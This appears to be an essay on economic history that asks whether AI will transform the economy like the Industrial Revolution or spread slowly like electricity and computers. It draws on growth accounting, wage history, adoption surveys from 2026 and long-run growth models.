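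The share depends on what we include in the total. Kanefsky's figures leave out horses and human muscle, which did much of the country's work. Morris's broader estimates cover food, animal feed, firewood and building materials as well as coal. By his breakdown, fossil fuels provided 18% of energy capture in the leading Western region in 1800 and still only 45% in 1900, even though steam had passed half of British industrial power soon after 1830. Anyone who uses energy as a model for AI's share of influence, as Dewey did, also has to choose what to include in the total.

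### Why steam added so little at first

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker in two parts. One part comes from giving each worker more steam power, which he calculated by multiplying the growth of horsepower per worker by the share of national income that owners earned from their engines. Between 1800 and 1830, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but that share was only 0.4%, so this part was about 0.02% a year.

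The other part comes from steam power becoming cheaper. After adjusting for inflation, a horsepower cost £3.90 less per year in 1910 than in 1870. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, this saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

Crafts did similar calculations for railways and added the results together:

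| Period | Contribution of steam engines and railways to annual growth in output per worker |
| --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution was tiny during the Industrial Revolution and largest about eighty years after Watt's patent. Even at its peak, it was smaller than the contribution of computers to American productivity between 1974 and 1990. Crafts attributes the delay mainly to cost. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, and water remained a good alternative in many places. Engineers then learned to build reliable boilers for high-pressure steam. A pre-Watt engine burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took 12.5 pounds in Watt's engine, 5 in engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in those of the early twentieth.

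In the terms used earlier for AI, steam had a large activity share in 1830 but probably a much smaller removal share. It supplied 47% of the power in Kanefsky's table, but many factory owners could have used water instead and lost much less than 47% of their output. A technology can therefore account for a large share of an activity decades before it has a large effect.

Crafts's method can miss benefits that steam brought to other industries without its owners earning anything from them. He argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had originally developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been much larger later, when better engines gave factories a smoother flow of power and helped industry concentrate in cities. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested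 in something else. But these limits mostly concern the later period, so they give little reason to think that steam transformed the economy before 1830.

### A slower revolution than historians once thought

The economists Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated how fast Britain grew, which did much to change historians' view that the whole economy took off in the late eighteenth century. One problem with older estimates was that they gave too much weight to cotton, which grew much faster than most industries. For example, if cotton output grows by 7% a year and everything else by 1%, an economy that is 5% cotton grows by 1.3%, but an economist who mistakenly gives cotton a weight of 20% will get 2.2%. Cotton's actual share of the British economy was about 1% in the early 1780s and 7–8% by 1811–13, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson cite.

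The largest revision was to total factor productivity, the growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. An estimate from 1981 had it growing by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. The revised figures in Crafts are much lower:

| Period | GDP growth per year | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1780 | 0.6% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
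| 1831–1873 | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Most of the growth between 1780 and 1831 came from more workers and more capital. Output per worker also rose slowly, by an average of less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, and its growth rate reached about 0.8% only by 1860, according to a later Crafts paper cited by ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank. Crafts (2021) reviewed the research in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* and again found a gradual acceleration instead of a take-off, though he noted that its causes remain controversial.

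These figures are a problem for definitions of transformative AI that set a threshold for growth. Britain was the leading industrial country, yet its growth rate rose only fourfold between 1760–80 and 1831–73. A threshold of three to five times the historical average for productivity growth doesn't work either if that average was close to zero, because almost any growth would pass. An economist in 1820 with perfect statistics might have seen a fairly ordinary boom. The Industrial Revolution was so large because growth continued. At 0.75% a year, productivity doubles about every 93 years.

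### The handloom weavers

Machines changed work first in cotton, where people could see both the gains and the losses. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, the best machines had cut this to 300 hours. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, and manufacturers needed far more people to weave it into cloth. Weavers still used handlooms, mostly at home, so their pay rose and thousands of people took up the trade, including many former spinners.

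The weavers' high pay also gave inventors a reason to replace them. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that the first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, was only about half as fast as a good handloom weaver. It could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, paid women less than the weavers earned, and had a new machine for preparing the yarn that let one woman and an assistant run two looms. If weavers had earned less, inventors would have needed a much better loom to make power weaving profitable.

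The following figures come from Acemoglu and Johnson. There were 240 old pence in a pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Power looms | almost none | 14,150 |

Handloom weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, more than halved in fourteen years. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by 1818–25, counting flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat equally. Yet about 250,000 people still worked as handloom weavers in 1834. Some valued their independence, but most had few alternatives, since factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820.

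The power loom can't fully explain the fall in pay before 1820. Allen's estimates suggest that a power loom of that time wove about as fast as a good handloom weaver and ran for somewhat longer hours. At that rate, 14,150 looms did at most about a tenth of the country's weaving. The trade was also easy to learn, and 56,000 more people had joined it since 1806, which would have pushed pay down even without machines. Allen places the decisive collapse in pay in the 1820s, when power looms were improving and spreading quickly. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, enough to explain why the weavers' pay never recovered.

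The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book explaining that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him. Weavers had benefited when spinning, the stage before theirs, was automated, but were ruined once machines took over weaving too. Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to have similarly mixed effects, raising average productivity while replacing many workers, unless it also creates new tasks for people.

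### Who else gained, and when

Weavers were an extreme case, so economists also estimate wages across the whole country. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several estimates of how much real wages rose between 1770 and 1833, which range from 8% to 40%. Even 40% over 63 years is only about half a percent a year, and they conclude that wages were roughly flat from the end of the eighteenth century until at least the 1820s. They think prosperity spread more widely only after about 1850.

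The historian Pete Maw, in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, interprets the period more favourably. The national average combines stagnant wages in the rural south with fast-rising wages in the industrial north, where even farm workers earned more because factories competed for labour. British workers were also much better paid than most workers in Asia. But Maw agrees that average income grew faster than wages, and that landowners and manufacturers gained more than workers.

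Others think incomes began to rise much earlier. The economists Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated annual instead of daily earnings and found growth from the late sixteenth century, according to a summary by the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank that favours free markets. Incomes grew because people worked more days each year. They gave up free time to earn the extra money, so it isn't clear that they were better off.

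Crafts gives two further reasons not to see slow wage growth as proof that owners took all the gains. First, *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2023) finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up fairly well with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but less well against the prices of what they bought. Cheaper cloth, for example, helps a family less if it spends most of its money on food. Second, Crafts's 2021 review argues that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome, because the population was rising so fast. In earlier centuries, such a rise could easily have made people poorer.

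Health improved even less than wages. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose by only about two years over a century of industrialisation, from 39 in the 1750s to 41.1 in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s, according to figures from a 2018 Bank of England event. It varied much more by place. Around 1840, it was 45 in rural Surrey and 25 in Manchester, the leading factory town, according to Maw. British men also became shorter on average. Most British people who worked through the Industrial Revolution died before the enormous gain in life expectancy shown in Muehlhauser's global chart.

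The pessimists therefore seem right about the first two generations, at least for weavers and people in the large towns. The optimists have a good case that Britain avoided something worse and an overwhelming one about the twentieth century, though that century's gains came too late for anyone who lost a livelihood in 1820.

### One technology or many

O'Brien's *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* describes industrialisation as a long process with two stages. In the first, Britain built up productive farms, coal mines, overseas trade and a powerful navy to protect it. Each farm worker produced so much food that other people could work in towns. New technology became decisive only in the second stage. Much of it also depended on materials and skills from abroad. Lancashire's cotton came from slave plantations in the Americas, and its methods of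 dyeing and printing cloth drew on skills from India, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and France.

Scholars also disagree about which part of this mixture mattered most. Some emphasise culture, especially the links between scientists and businessmen, while others emphasise the political institutions that protected property after 1688. Allen objects that these theories explain why people might have responded well to opportunities, but not why the opportunities appeared when they did. He argues that high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing. These explanations can be combined, and most historians think that several conditions had to come together. A steam engine was not enough by itself, since Hero of Alexandria described a working one in ancient times and no industrial revolution followed.

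This complicates the comparison with AI, because it sets a single technology against everything that changed in Britain and later in the rest of the world. If AI must be the main cause of a transition to count as transformative, steam would probably fail the same test, since Crafts concludes that its impact was never large enough to dominate British growth, even in the nineteenth century. A test that only requires AI to be necessary for the transition is much easier, and coal, iron and perhaps even productive farmland would pass it too.

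Karnofsky's rough definition falls between these two tests, since it counts AI as transformative if it "precipitates" a transition. By that standard, the best candidates in Britain might be the early spinning machines, many of which ran on muscle or water. They created the demand for weavers that made power looms worth inventing, and the growing factories later gave engineers a large market for better steam engines. The first technology in such a chain could count as transformative even if later ones caused most of the change.

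AI could also supply more of the chain itself. People made every improvement to the steam engine, and took about eighty years to make it cheap and efficient enough to have a large effect on growth. AI that could do most of the work of invention might shorten such delays and produce several of the necessary technologies at once. But much of what O'Brien describes, including Britain's farms, trade and navy, was not invention. These had taken generations to build and were in place before steam made much difference.

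## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and whether AI will follow them

Electricity and computers, like steam, took decades to raise productivity. Both are general-purpose technologies that fell short of a revolution. Many people who expect AI's effects to come slowly think it will spread much as these two did.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three tests for a general-purpose technology are wide use, steady improvement and further invention in the industries that adopt it. The need for further invention helps explain why the benefits come slowly. A factory owner gained little from an electric motor until somebody had designed machines and buildings to suit it. Few people would design those while motors were expensive and unreliable, and motor makers had less reason to improve a product that few factories could use, so both kinds of work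 could be delayed for a long time.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar use a similar definition in *Economic Transformations* (2005), but add that the technology must be recognisable as a single technology throughout its life. They count 24 such technologies in history. The list begins with the domestication of plants and includes printing, the railway and lean production, a way of running factories with very little stock. Technologies that meet the definition can therefore differ greatly in the size of their effects, as farming and lean production do.

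AI has improved quickly, and it has paying customers in industries from software and finance to construction and restaurants, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Other inventions already build on it, although nobody knows yet how important they will be. It is less clear that AI is a separate technology. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) presents it as the latest stage of digital computing, after mainframes, personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks it is probably a distinct technology. If ITIF is right, that is some reason to expect AI to pay off sooner, because businesses have spent decades buying the computers and collecting the data it needs.

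Even a very popular invention may raise growth only for a while, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) illustrate with the light bulb. Suppose a new tool makes workers 10% more productive and takes ten years to reach them all. Growth would be almost one percentage point a year higher for those ten years and would then fall back, although output would stay 10% higher. General-purpose technologies affect growth for longer because they lead to further inventions. Baily and his co-authors consider it an open question how much generative AI will contribute to innovation.

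### Electricity in American factories

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, so owners built factories several storeys high and packed the machines in along the shafts. The shafts kept turning even when only one machine was in use.

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 80% in 1929, according to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). This rise took about 30 years, while steam took roughly a century to gain a similar share in Britain.

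Most factory owners saved little when they first switched to electricity, because they replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. They could then take down the shafts, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and move into single-storey buildings with lighter roofs and better light. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the new factories also gave workers more autonomy, so owners had to change how they hired and trained people.

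In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David explained why the change took so long. Few owners would abandon a factory that still worked just to save on power, so new layouts appeared first in fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway. Electricity also had to become cheaper. In the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened, productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade. David statistically linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

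Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, before most of the productivity gains came. Steam's share of activity also rose well before its effects appeared. If AI follows the same pattern, it could do a large part of the world's office work for years before economists find much benefit in the national statistics.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. From 1973 to 1995, while businesses bought millions of computers, it grew only about 1.5% a year. Growth then rose to around 3% for roughly a decade before falling back.

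The delay arose partly because computers made up only a few per cent of business capital in the 1980s, too little to change the national figures much. Companies also had to reorganise. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that the gains from computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year, probably because firms needed time to change how they worked.

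Reorganising can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a company has 100 employees and moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its procedures. Output falls by about 5% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls. The redesign is an investment, but statisticians have no machine or building to count. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this dip and the later recovery the productivity J-curve.

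Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects on productivity, but that the first two took a long time to do so. Kishtainy also notes that computing raised productivity faster than early steam did. Whether this means delays are getting shorter depends on when we start counting. The computer's delay was about 25 years from the first microprocessor in 1971, but more than 40 from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, which is no shorter than electricity's. The same problem applies to AI, whose delay could be counted from the neural networks of the 1950s or from ChatGPT in 2022.

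### Garfinkel's two claims

In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Earlier general-purpose technologies led to broad economic, military and political changes, but usually very gradually and at different times in different places, because of many practical obstacles. Garfinkel also argues that AI could become a revolutionary technology. If it eventually replaced human labour in most fields, the closest comparisons would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

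Both claims could be true, because AI might spread like electricity for twenty years and then become good enough to replace people in most work. A slow start is therefore weak evidence against Garfinkel's second claim, which depends on how much labour AI can eventually replace.

The important difference between AI and earlier technologies is what happens to people after a machine takes over their task. Electricity and the machines it powered destroyed many jobs, but they also created work for engineers, telephone operators and technicians. Kishtainy calls this a reinstatement effect, which became stronger from the second half of the nineteenth century and pushed wages up. The effect depends on new tasks that people do better than machines. If AI could learn the new tasks as quickly as the old ones, employers would have little reason to hire people for them, and the history of electricity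 would be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technology to its effects into stages. The table lists these stages with AI examples from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference and the matching stages for factory electricity.

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI | What can slow it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
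| Invention | Generators and motors | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Application | Motors small enough for one machine | Code editors with AI | Products have to be reliable |
| Early adoption | A motor in place of the steam engine | People making simple apps | Users have to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Factories with a new layout | Highly personalised software | Organisations and laws have to change |

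Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but that loop took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Hospitals have the same problem. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

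Outside medicine and transport, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower learning because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. They also think people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do, as happened after earlier waves of automation, and that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns that adoption figures can mislead. Millions of people can get access to a new AI model on the day a company releases it, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Most doctors in one American survey used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% a year earlier.

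In its paper, ITIF is more sceptical, doubting that AI will bring as large a change as electricity, which made possible lighting, refrigerators, washing machines, television and computers, or even the internet of 1995–2020. It argues that for most consumers, moving from an offline life to a smartphone was a bigger change than moving from a search engine to a chatbot. It also points out that the main ideas behind AI are decades old.

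The age of the ideas behind AI is a weak argument, because electricity also took a long time to spread. Michael Faraday showed how to generate it with a magnet in 1831, about ninety years before electric motors transformed American factories. The comparison with electricity is also uneven, because it sets more than a century of inventions against a few years of chatbots. ITIF's point about consumers is stronger. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) is much more optimistic about AI but still calls it "a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century.

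Narayanan and Kapoor don't share ITIF's doubts about how large AI's effects will be. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". AI could therefore be transformative in Karnofsky's sense and normal in Narayanan's. Karnofsky and Narayanan would then disagree mainly about speed, and about whether AI could ever become powerful enough to overcome the usual obstacles.

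### Why AI might spread faster

Electricity needed power stations, cables and new machines, while AI reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have. *Closer to Language than Steam* argues that AI's benefits could therefore arrive much sooner, and points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives good reasons to distrust the famous figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months. People often compare it with the early growth of social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, or of Spotify, which was at first open only by invitation. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access probably makes adoption slightly faster. David's history supports this view, since American factories could buy electric motors long before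 they learned how to use them well.

AI might also help with its own adoption. Unlike a motor, an AI agent can help reorganise the workplace around it by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, drafting new procedures and answering employees' questions. In 2025, OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do much of this work. If AI takes over more of it, the costs of reorganising will fall, but somebody will still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, negotiate with staff and get regulators' approval.

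Unwritten knowledge may be less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor think. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests that companies could pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train AI on the recordings. He thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. That is too simple, because people may not let a technology do a job until long after it is able to. But Garfinkel's revolutionary case does assume that AI will eventually cover that full range.

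Reasoning models caught on slowly at first, but their later spread partly undercuts the view that habits change slowly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to reason at length, and the use of these models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. A company can remove some obstacles for hundreds of millions of people with one update, which no maker of electric motors could do.

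The most important reply is that AI could speed up invention itself. Crafts concludes that the essence of the first industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention". Kishtainy thinks AI is probably another such method. If so, AI could help design its own applications and perhaps its successors. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces still better AI.

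Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI can't remove obstacles outside AI. A new drug still needs clinical trials, for example, however quickly AI discovers it. This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for software, which can be ready to use as soon as it passes its tests. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The guide said AI researchers were nowhere close to it. Just over a year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement.

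Some of AI's influence may not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm with AI without going through the slow process of adoption. For such attacks, they argue instead that society can build up its defences. AI's share of influence could therefore rise quickly in computer security while staying small in hospitals and courts.

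### What the adoption figures show

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely across surveys from 2026. The table draws on *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which also explains why the figures differ. The latest Census figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied), and the survey of executives comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

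| Who answered or paid | What counts as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A representative sample of American businesses (US Census Bureau, September–October 2026) | Any business use in the previous two weeks | 24.6% |
| American customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending (September 2026) | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (published February 2026) | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
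| Respondents in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue (McKinsey, May–June 2026) | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to American businesses in general, because the others over-represent particular customers or large organisations. It has risen quickly, from 17.3% in November 2025. Over the six surveys to early October 2026, use averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees but only 21.1% among those with five to nine, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

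Longer comparisons are difficult because the Census Bureau keeps changing its survey question. It originally asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked since 19 October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

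These figures measure how many businesses use AI, not how much of their work it does. If a census in 1900 had asked factories whether they had used electricity in the previous two weeks, a factory with one electric light bulb could have answered yes. Devine's figures for electric motors measure a share of power, so a fair comparison would need AI's share of working time or output.

Data on hours of use suggest a much smaller role for AI, at least until early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Yotzov and his co-authors found that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, but their use averaged just 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. But hours of use can understate AI's activity share, because an agent may work all night after a person spends five minutes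 giving it instructions.

The effects on business have been small too. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Among McKinsey's respondents, 37% credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's earnings. In June 2025, 57% of American adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, but only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring someone, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

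Executives expect AI to have more effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is about half a percentage point a year. David's estimate of the gain from electric motors in the 1920s was about five times as large, although it covered only manufacturing.

On balance, these data favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the first few years. AI is reaching businesses quickly, but many use it lightly and few had noticed large effects by early 2026. Most of the evidence about effects is older than GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026, so it can't show what businesses will do with AI that can work for longer without help.

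### What evidence would separate the two views

Many commonly cited signs can't settle the dispute. The number of chatbot users fits either view, and so do several years of flat productivity, because even a revolutionary technology could need a period of reorganisation before it raised productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor warn their supporters not to treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, since they expect slow effects however fast AI improves.

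Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI has broken with the normal pattern:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI performs.
- AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight.
- The harm they do grows faster than people's ability to control it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting AI's progress.
- Labour markets, schools and laws face changes within months that they would need years to absorb.

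Predictable performance is poor evidence that AI is a normal technology, because a steady trend could still lead to machines that replace most workers. Makrehchi also counts the Industrial Revolution as a change that societies absorbed, so AI could pass all five of his tests for continuity and still be transformative. His test of self-improvement is more useful, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree that successful self-improvement would count against their view.

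Kapoor and his co-authors have started to collect evidence on this by asking AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see a growing gap between how well AI does such work and how well it does tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. They plan to repeat the evaluation with better models. The case for slow change will weaken if reviewers begin to accept the papers, and weaken further if the research improves the next models.

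The delay between ability and use would also help test the comparison with electricity. If AI can do a company's bookkeeping in 2027, the comparison will look poor if most companies hand over the work by 2029, and good if they still employ as many bookkeepers in 2040. New companies are especially worth watching because they have no old procedures to replace. New factories were likewise the first to use the new layouts, and Yotzov and his co-authors already find more AI use in younger firms. The next question is whether those firms grow much faster than their older rivals and take their customers.

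To test Garfinkel's revolutionary case, economists would also have to track the new tasks AI creates. Suppose companies start to need people who design and supervise teams of AI agents. If companies are still hiring more people for this work five years later, people will have found new work, as they did after electrification. If AI soon takes over the supervising as well, and then the next new job, it will be doing something no earlier general-purpose technology did.

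## Defining the transition by faster economic growth

If AI could take over each new kind of job soon after people invented it, the economy might grow much faster. Many researchers therefore define the transition by a growth rate instead of calling it "as large as the Industrial Revolution". The best-known version is Cotra's tenfold acceleration in growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year.

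### Why 30%

If the long-run estimates are roughly right, the economic growth rate has already increased tenfold twice. According to Davidson, it took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold increase would take it to 30%, so a 30% threshold expresses the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a growth rate.

An economy that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

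| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.03 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Ten years at 30% would bring as much growth as 89 years at 3%.

Defining transformative AI by a growth rate also lets economists test forecasts of it. Cotra had put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked whether economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% until 2100. Growth that slow would rule out AI that met her definition this century. He found no such reasons and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

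*Forecasting transformative AI*, by Karnofsky, considers AI that could automate nearly all the human work that advances science and technology, which might mean economic growth of 100% a year or more. A sceptic can reply that the world doesn't change that fast, since its economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky thinks this is a good reason to doubt that such AI will arrive very soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive within a century, because growth was not always so steady.

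### Growth before the twentieth century

The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0, using DeLong's estimates:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
| --- | --- |
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson explains this pattern as a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes, each much faster than the one before. In his preferred version, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry.

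A new growth mode can exist for a long time before it noticeably raises total growth. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is then 3.3%. After ten years, the new sector is 9% of the economy and total growth is 5.5%. After twenty years, it is more than half of the economy and total growth is about 17%.

Hanson then asked how fast the economy might grow in a fourth mode. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 when farming replaced hunting, and by a factor of about 144 when industry replaced farming. A similar drop from the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would give a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

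Two transitions are very little evidence for such a forecast. The starting figure of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because it implies growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the change from farming to industry was slow and still under way. In his simpler model, the doubling time after the next transition could be anywhere from a few weeks to four years. Using only data up to 1900, that model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

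David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, treats the acceleration as a single continuous process. The simplest form of the equation in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, and s and B are constants. If B were 0, the growth rate would never change. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that takes 9.3. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years, and output becomes infinite on a particular date.

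Roodman hoped to avoid this absurd result by adding random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he simulated many alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. But when he started the simulations from the actual output of 2019, nearly all of them exploded, with 2047 as the median year. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043.

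Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode. An earlier forecast gives reason to distrust the date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

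### Poor data and a long slowdown

Roodman's earliest figure for world output, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so nearly all his early output figures are in effect population figures, which are educated guesses. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman conceded that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may give no more insight than an informal debate.

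The data don't fit his equation very well either. When he fitted it only to figures from before 1820, actual output in that year was higher than in about 95% of his simulations. Predictions made the same way for 1870 and 1913 were also too low. This suggests that the nineteenth century was a break with the past, as most economic papers on very long-run growth also assume. Since 1990, output has been lower than the equation predicts. Without the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly double the real figure. If we start from 3% growth instead, the equation puts the explosion around 2080.

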